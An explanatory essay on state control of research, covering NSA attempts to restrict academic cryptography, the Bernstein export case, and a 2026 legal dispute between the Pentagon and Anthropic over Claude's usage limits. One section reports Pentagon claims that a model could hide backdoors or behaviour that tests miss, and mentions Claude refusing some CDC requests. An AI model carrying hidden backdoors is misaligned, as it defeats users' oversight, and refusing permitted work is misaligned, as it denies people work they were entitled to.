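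Scientists kept some control even when governments spent large sums. Kurchatov directed the science of an enormous project, just as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos, because their governments had nobody else who could do it. Neither man could decide whether to build the bomb or what to do with it. The kind of regime mattered most to scientists who fell out with it. Oliphant lost a committee seat and Joliot-Curie kept his professorship, while Soviet physicists had reason to fear for their lives.

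The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five countries, and they were not independent of one another. Most of the leading British scientists joined the American project, the Soviet Union copied an American bomb, and France did not decide to build one until years after the others. No government spent heavily while leaving nuclear scientists in charge of policy, so nobody knows whether that would have worked. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that American scientists would have kept their say over the bomb even if Bush had found a civilian agency to build the plants.

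## Has a research field kept its freedom when security agencies wanted control?

Atomic bombs needed huge plants, and whoever supplied the money and materials ended up making most of the decisions. Cryptography, the science of writing and breaking codes, needs little more than paper and a computer. In the 1970s, American academics began publishing important work that alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. The academics kept the freedom to publish their ideas, but they didn't get similar freedom to share encryption software until 2000.

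### Why the NSA objected

Two people who wanted to write to each other in code had always needed to agree on a secret key beforehand, for instance by courier. In 1976 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published a way to agree on a key through messages anyone could read, and their ideas became the basis of public-key cryptography. The two people openly choose a large prime number p and another number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder from dividing gᵃ by p. The other does the same with a secret number b. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by p again. Both get the same remainder, which they use as their key. An eavesdropper who saw both messages would have to work back to a or b, which takes an impractical amount of computing if p is large enough. In other public-key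 systems, a person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps private the key that unlocks it.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for a National Academy of Sciences panel, describes the government's worry that published research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes the NSA could not easily break, show them that their existing codes were weak, or help them break American codes. Some American encoding machines dated from just after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing new ones to last until 2030, so a single published advance could shorten the life of a lot of equipment.

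But secrecy had a drawback in cryptography that it had not had in bomb physics in 1940. Businesses were coming to depend on electronic communications and needed strong encryption to guard against fraud. Wallerstein pointed out that foreign agents might try to cause economic chaos by tampering with data, so too much secrecy could itself harm national security.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

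In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the IEEE and the authors might be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, because the government treated some cryptography as a munition. Meyer, an IEEE member, gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalled that the penalty was something like five years in jail. He asked Stanford's general counsel for advice.

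The IEEE went ahead with the session at Cornell on 10 October. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the session featured work by Hellman and his students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle. Faculty advisers presented some of the graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally, and the government took no action.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, then the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. But an internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the agency had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, though the two men had worked it out without secret material. This position resembled the legal category of Restricted Data, which covers nuclear information that is secret from the moment it exists, but Congress had never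 passed such a law for cryptography.

The government did have power over patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office told him it had invoked the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he disclosed the principles of his invention to anyone but federal agents, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office did not give a reason, say how long the order would last or tell him how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

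Both cases caused a furore in the press. The government rescinded Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order that October.

### Grants with conditions

The NSA had more influence over researchers who needed federal money. Most of them applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for university research. In 1975 one of its grantees asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography, and the NSF's lawyers found no basis for this. Two NSA officials visited the NSF in May 1977 to discuss coordination. An NSF officer agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for review but said the NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

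In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented a widely used public-key system. The NSA thought that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men seek NSA support instead. The NSF funded Adleman that December on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold back publication for up to sixty days while the government reviewed them.

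Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that this conflicted with its policy. It also thought the clause was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The university negotiated different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

Federal money gave the government a say over publication, as it had in 1940. Columbia accepted the government's secrecy terms then, but MIT could later bargain over a single clause. The cryptographers also had a civilian funder that expected the security agency to explain its actions.

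### Inman's bill and the voluntary scheme

Inman first tried to have a law drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, according to a Stanford Magazine account quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). The bill was "dead on arrival" for political reasons, according to the NSA's history.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member study group in 1980. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered making all authors submit cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. It rejected the idea, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. None of its members had sought a security clearance for the work, so the NSA could not show them its best evidence.

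The group instead proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two of its members, and the President's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

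Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the proposal. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to only two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, since authors sent their work to the journals and the NSA at the same time.

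Gregory Breit's 1940 scheme had also been voluntary, but under it physicists judged other physicists' papers, and nearly everyone feared a German bomb. The NSA was asking academics to take its word about a danger it could not describe. The 46 papers apparently contained little of what the agency feared, although authors with more sensitive work may not have submitted it.

### Bernstein sues over the export rules

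The export rules that Meyer had cited remained in force. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle to show that a one-way hash function, a common mathematical tool, could form the core of an encryption method. The program filled fewer than four printed pages and would not run as submitted, because he had left out the hash function. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the program, the instructions in English and the academic paper. It withdrew its claim that the paper needed a licence in June 1995, after he had sued.

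In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules were not much better for Bernstein. An American could send a printed book of encryption code abroad without a licence, but not the same code on a floppy disk. Posting the code online usually counted as exporting it. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge the final decision in court.

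A district judge ruled for Bernstein under both sets of rules, and an appeals panel agreed two to one in May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning that they stopped speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rules did not require the government to decide quickly, allow prompt review by a court, or go to court itself to prove its case, all of which it must do when it makes people get permission to speak.

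The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher replied that "one drop" of function could not remove the protection speech would otherwise have. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, thought encryption code was mainly a tool, because most people who download it want to keep their messages private and have no interest in reading the code.

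Bernstein's victory stopped being a precedent on 30 September 1999, when the appeals court voted to rehear the case with a larger group of judges and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing could take place, the government announced that it would change the rules. In January 2000 it exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein complained in 2002 that the new rules were still a prior restraint, but academics could post their code with far less trouble than before.

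### Why the cryptographers did better than the physicists

The cryptographers' greatest advantage was that their work cost little and required no materials from the government. The NSA could make it harder to get a grant, but Hellman's group did not need a reactor or uranium to publish at Cornell, and neither did Bernstein to write Snuffle.

They also had customers outside the government. Fletcher wrote that the needs of modern communications had helped turn cryptography from a government preserve into a civilian science. Companies wanted to sell encryption abroad and disliked the export rules, though some kept quiet because they needed licences from the same officials. In 1945, by contrast, nobody outside the government had much use for plutonium.

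American rules could not stop a mathematician in another country from publishing or a foreign company from selling encryption. The Commerce Department exempted most software that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but it refused to exempt encryption. The rules could therefore hold back American authors without keeping an encryption method from anyone.

The courts' contribution is harder to judge. The timing suggests officials wanted to avoid another defeat in court, but they never had to obey a final ruling, and businesses wanted the same change. The courts also had nothing to do with the earlier successes. The secrecy orders ended after they drew publicity, Inman's bill failed for political reasons, and review stayed voluntary because the study group had doubts. After those successes, academics could mostly publish ideas as they liked, almost two decades before they could freely post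 code.

### The hydrogen bomb article

A judge did stop publication in another field. In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to bar *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the case the only one in which a court directly addressed information that the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment it is created.

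The magazine had a recent precedent in its favour. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". The Wisconsin judge thought publishing a hydrogen bomb design did meet this standard, reasoning that people killed in a nuclear war could not exercise free speech. He barred *The Progressive* from printing the article.

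The order kept the secret only until a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter with much of the same content. The government then dropped its case, and no higher court decided whether the judge had been right. The government faced the same problem as Szilard in 1939, because one publisher was enough to make everyone else's silence pointless.

### Classified or free

In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences review concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken the country's security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The Reagan administration took a similar view in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued on 21 September 1985, which set the government's general rule for university research.

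The directive covers fundamental research, which means basic and applied research in science and engineering in which researchers ordinarily publish their results and share them widely. If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at a university, the government has to classify it. Unless the research is classified, officials may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it. This rules out a middle category of work that is not secret but still needs permission.

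The directive allows restrictions in "applicable U.S. statutes", which leaves room for the Atomic Energy Act and export law. This mattered in Bernstein's case. The Commerce Department's export controls exempted most software that came out of fundamental research but not encryption software, so he had to rely on the Constitution.

Directive 189 is still in force. Mayer Brown, a law firm, called it "still-current" in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026). COGR (2025), which represents research institutions on federal rules, reported that the Defense Department had reaffirmed the directive in guidance released in August 2025. Under the guidance, officials should avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a law or regulation requires them.

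The government has tightened its rules on whom scientists may work with. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, the 2025 defence law bars Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced further steps against foreign influence and theft in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, says that American research "remains open" and promises to reduce over-classification. It also calls for automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of some funded projects, and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities such as listed Chinese military companies.

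Congress has so far not adopted some stricter proposals. It dropped one that would have required universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs. Still, a professor in 2026 has more freedom over what to publish than over whom to work with. Directive 189 does little to protect the choice of collaborators, because most of the new rules set conditions on funding rather than forbid publication.

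### Could the government classify AI research?

Mark and Scher work for organizations concerned with AI safety and think restricting dangerous AI is sound policy. They looked for restrictions that courts would uphold. One of their proposals would let the government classify research on AI methods, even when private researchers had done it without government money. They conclude that enforcing this proposal would probably be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

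Classifying a paper would not be enough to stop a private publisher from printing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, but the government still had to go to court to try to block their publication, and it lost. To block an AI paper, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher thought this would take hard evidence, and in September 2025 they knew of no demonstrated AI disaster comparable to the destructive power of nuclear weapons.

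More capable models may supply better evidence, but the test also concerns the effects of one particular publication. A paper on a more efficient way to train models would cause a catastrophe only if somebody obtained the computer chips, trained a dangerous model and then misused it or lost control of it, so the harm would be far from direct and immediate. A paper with tested instructions for using an existing model to make a biological weapon would come much closer. The government's own strategy could also weaken its case in court, because the strategy lists AI among the technologies whose timing and implications for national security "remain uncertain".

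Even so, Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable administrative model. Under it, certain agencies could classify particular kinds of AI research, and anyone who published that research would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. Congress would have to pass a new law first, because courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance.

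The Act is a weaker precedent than it looks. Its "born secret" rule has survived largely because the government rarely tests it against outsiders. Prosecutors often avoid such cases because a trial could reveal more secrets. The one attempt to stop a magazine from publishing ended without a final ruling. Nuclear weapons design also had few independent researchers, while people in many countries publish AI research and can build on one another's work.

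The cryptography scheme would also be hard to copy. Wallerstein thought it depended on a field with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and on an agency that understood the subject well enough to judge the papers. AI has far more researchers and papers.

### Why a model may get less protection than an idea

A government may find it easier to control the models themselves. Training sets an AI model's weights, the numbers (often billions or trillions of them) that determine how the model responds. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, since people write, read and argue about them. They doubt that courts will protect weights, because people don't discuss the individual numbers. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people do not normally read.

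They rely on *Bernstein*, which they read as denying protection to object code. But Fletcher ruled only on source code and left object code undecided, and the court later withdrew her opinion. Nelson's dissent supports their argument better. Most people who download a model want to use it, just as most people who download encryption software want to encrypt something. A researcher who publishes weights so that colleagues can study how a model works would have a stronger claim to protection, because the weights would be part of a scientific exchange.

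Even if courts protected model weights as speech, the government could still require a licence to release them. Mark and Scher think such a law could survive if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions, gave applicants access to the courts and made the government justify every refusal. The encryption rules failed because they lacked these safeguards, but Congress could include them in an AI law. Judges might be stricter if the safety tests in effect decided which subjects a model could discuss, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that restrict speech based on its content.

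The Constitution would protect an academic who wants to publish much better than an employee of a frontier AI lab (a company building the most capable general-purpose models). Mark and Scher expect commercial research to count as speech, but perhaps with less protection. Export law exempts fundamental research only if the researchers have not accepted secrecy for commercial or security reasons, so methods a company keeps as trade secrets do not qualify. A company can also agree to government secrecy in a contract, as Columbia did in 1940. Its researchers would then have no prior restraint to challenge, because their employer would have consented.

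## How much control has the US government taken over AI labs?

The sharpest dispute so far between the US government and a frontier AI lab began over Anthropic's limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

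As of early December 2026, the US government has not taken over any AI lab. It threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms but never carried out the threat. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but a court order stops the administration from enforcing a much wider ban. The government has also begun to influence when labs release their best models, though the public knows much less about how it does this.

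### From contract to ban

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov. For them, the ban on the two uses was only contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the ban.

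That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Amodei thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law did not reassure him. He made a more technical point about weapons, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough when a mistake might be so grave. Training and testing a model gives a company an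 advantage in judging what the model cannot do, but not in deciding what surveillance the law should allow. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would formally declare it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems.

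Hegseth also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The 1950 law lets the President require companies to accept and give priority to contracts needed for national defence. Using it against Anthropic would have gone much further than a ban, because the company could no longer have refused to supply the Pentagon. Nobody has tested whether the Act allows the government to remove a supplier's terms.

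Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" in a post. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

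*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* points out that, read literally, this barred a defence contractor from using Claude even for its customer service chatbot. Agencies began to comply within hours. The Treasury and the State Department cut Anthropic off, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

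Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws against risky suppliers

Hegseth used two laws at once, which led to two court cases with opposite results. Congress passed one in 2010 because it feared that foreign spies and saboteurs would reach military computer systems through their suppliers. It passed the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Both require the Secretary to find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

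| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier from work on national security systems | Exclude the supplier from the Pentagon's information technology contracts and subcontracts |
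| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result so far | Judge set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. The government's lawyers later admitted that he had no authority for that order.

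### The government's case

Trump and Hegseth argued that the President and the military, not a technology company, decide how the country fights. Amodei accepted this in his public statement. He thought Anthropic was only describing the product it was willing to sell. The Pentagon thought a supplier that forbids a lawful use is making a military decision, because a commander who needs that use has to do without it.

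Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, supported the government in court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when the military depends on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses", because a commander has to know before an operation whether the software will work.

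The Pentagon gave three examples of this uncertainty. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had, in a conversation with another contractor, questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

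These three examples are not equally strong. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation, and nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop it. The real-time call is the strongest example. If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to decide individual cases during a war, which a general would understandably find intolerable.

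The government also argued that nobody can fully inspect a model. Engineers can't read a model's weights line by line as they can a program's code. In a four-page memorandum, Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed to share the general worry. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao: "This is a fundamental black box."

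### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic gave the district court detailed evidence that it could not interfere with an operation, and the government did not contest that evidence. A model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone can use it. The tests include prompts that imitate the jobs the model will do.

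The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might well switch Claude off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that the company might tamper with a future version. Hidden tampering is a reasonable concern, since a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's black box. The concern was therefore a good reason to test every lab's models more thoroughly, but it did little to justify excluding only Anthropic.

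The remaining difference was trust. The Pentagon said it could no longer rely on a company that had criticized it in the press. One could equally argue that a supplier that announces what it won't do is less likely to surprise its customer.

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic said it had never challenged the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers and negotiate terms. It objected that Hegseth had used a law against sabotage by hostile actors instead of the ordinary ways of ending a contract. It called this a punishment for its public statements and its position in the negotiations.

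### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude through its normal procedures. The government gave notice of an appeal a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), but did not ask for an emergency stay.

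On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an armed conflict. The ruling left Anthropic with protection from only one of the two courts.

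In her full judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the 2010 law covers covert acts by an adversary, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to reply before punishing it. She rejected only the general claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

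The way the Pentagon prepared the designation weakened its case. Its own regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. In 1942 General Groves had likewise judged both Leo Szilard's complaints and whether Szilard was a danger to security. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that officials who really feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon or, the day after designating it, told the company that a deal was close.

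She was right about the email. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is a little easier to reconcile with the ban, since the government can distrust a supplier that it would struggle to replace.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority opinion depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, reasoned that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. Under the majority's reading, this training manipulates the product's design and operation.

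Anthropic cannot reach an installed model, but the majority found this immaterial because the company could train its contract limits into the next one. Katsas wrote that a defence system running on Claude might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately. It agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the 2018 law requires before a designation, but called the error harmless (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

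Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, since Congress had put it beside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Otherwise, she warned, a contractor who enforces lawful limits in good faith must give in to the Secretary or risk being called a national security threat. According to the National Law Review, the ruling might even make a software company a risk if it can cut off customers who don't pay, because it could "deny" the government its service.

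Her warning matters especially for AI because every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the Secretary could probably find that any of these labs poses a risk. He would still have to show that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the judges accepted little evidence of that in this case. In practice, a lab's position now depends more on whether the Secretary trusts it than on the definition.

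### Was it punishment or a contract dispute?

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Judge Lin pointed out that it had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and raised no fear of sabotage until the press reported the dispute. The appeals court replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted against the company only when it refused the clause.

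The appeals court's account is more convincing for the Pentagon's own contracts, since Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and made it conditional on the clause. But a dispute over military contracts can't explain why the Treasury and the federal housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to drop it from work unrelated to the military. The appeals court was not reviewing those measures, and Lin's explanation, that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, fits them much better.

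The case is not over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is surely wrong, given how many suppliers the ruling could affect. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases in eight years are a weak basis for a forecast, though.

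### What the ban does in practice

The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end its dealings with Anthropic. Contractors have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq, though some may stop using it entirely because they cannot easily separate that work from the rest. Lin's injunction, now permanent, still blocks Trump's ban and the other designation.

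Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model to keep a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The worst of these losses did not happen, at least while the injunction held. In September the appeals court noted reports that investors valued the company at over $900 billion, far more than it could earn from the Pentagon.

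Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic anyway. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, for defending computer systems against attack, and briefed senior officials from several agencies on it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency soon began using Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a national security risk weeks earlier.

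The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the ban. In an internal message that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Hegseth could replace Anthropic, or at least believed he could, whereas Groves could not easily replace the physicists he wanted for Los Alamos in 1943, who had bargained more or less as a group.

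### Who decides when a model comes out

The government can also influence the labs through the release of new models. Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it does not create any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice in its article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

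The order is voluntary on paper, but "licensing" is a fair word for it because labs could expect consequences for ignoring it. A lab that has seen the Commerce Department pull two of a competitor's models from the market has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. In the early 1980s the National Security Agency also asked cryptographers to submit their papers voluntarily, but authors could ignore its advice and publish anyway.

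Export controls can restrict the use of an AI model even inside the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner there can count as an export, so a company with foreign customers and staff may find it hard to keep a controlled model in use. The Commerce Department held the same kind of power over encryption software in the 1990s. A lab ordered to withdraw a model could raise much the same objections as Daniel Bernstein did then, though perhaps with less success. If the lab instead agreed to wait, it would have no order to appeal.

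In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which dangers officials test for, what would lead them to object, or whether they treat all labs alike. Equal treatment is a concern because the company that had to withdraw its models in June was suing the Pentagon at the time.

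There is a good argument for giving the government some early access to models. Officials responsible for defending power stations and banks would want to know about a model that is very good at finding security flaws before criminals can use it, and Anthropic itself showed Mythos to the government before offering it outside the company. A published rule with deadlines and a right of appeal would give officials the same warning, and labs would know what was required of them.

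### Which of the five decisions has the government reached?

The government has gained the most control over how the labs' models are used. Any lab that wants Pentagon business must now accept all lawful uses, and it then has little say over what the military does with its models, particularly on classified networks, where it cannot see how they are used. But a lab can still refuse to sell, as Anthropic did. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, his work stayed with the government, whereas Anthropic still owns Claude and sells it to other customers. If a President carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the courts allowed it, labs would largely lose the freedom to refuse.

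The government also has a growing say over what labs may share, at least for finished models. It can delay a release by asking, and it has shown that it can reverse one. But the executive order provides for access to models, and the supply-chain laws cover government purchases, so neither lets officials stop a researcher from publishing a scientific paper.

The ban could still make people more careful about what they say. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the measures would chill professional debate about AI's dangers, and she agreed. If the appeals court was right that Anthropic's advocacy had nothing to do with its exclusion, researchers who criticize the Pentagon have less to fear, but they can't be sure which court judged the government's motives correctly.

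The government's control over research methods is mostly indirect. Nobody has ordered Anthropic to train Claude differently, but the D.C. Circuit accepted safety training as grounds for excluding a supplier. That gives any lab that wants military contracts a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it offers the Pentagon. Labs can limit the effect by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The ban affected other researchers' methods more directly, since the teams that the nuclear security agency told to pause had been using Anthropic's models in their work.

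The government's say over staff comes from security clearances, which people need for classified work, as they did from 1940. The supply-chain laws give the Pentagon no authority over whom a lab hires for unclassified work.

Those laws also do not let officials choose what a lab studies, and money gives them far less influence over that choice than it once did. Columbia's uranium physicists could not have gone far without federal money, but Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than a tenth of one percent of investors' valuation of the company.

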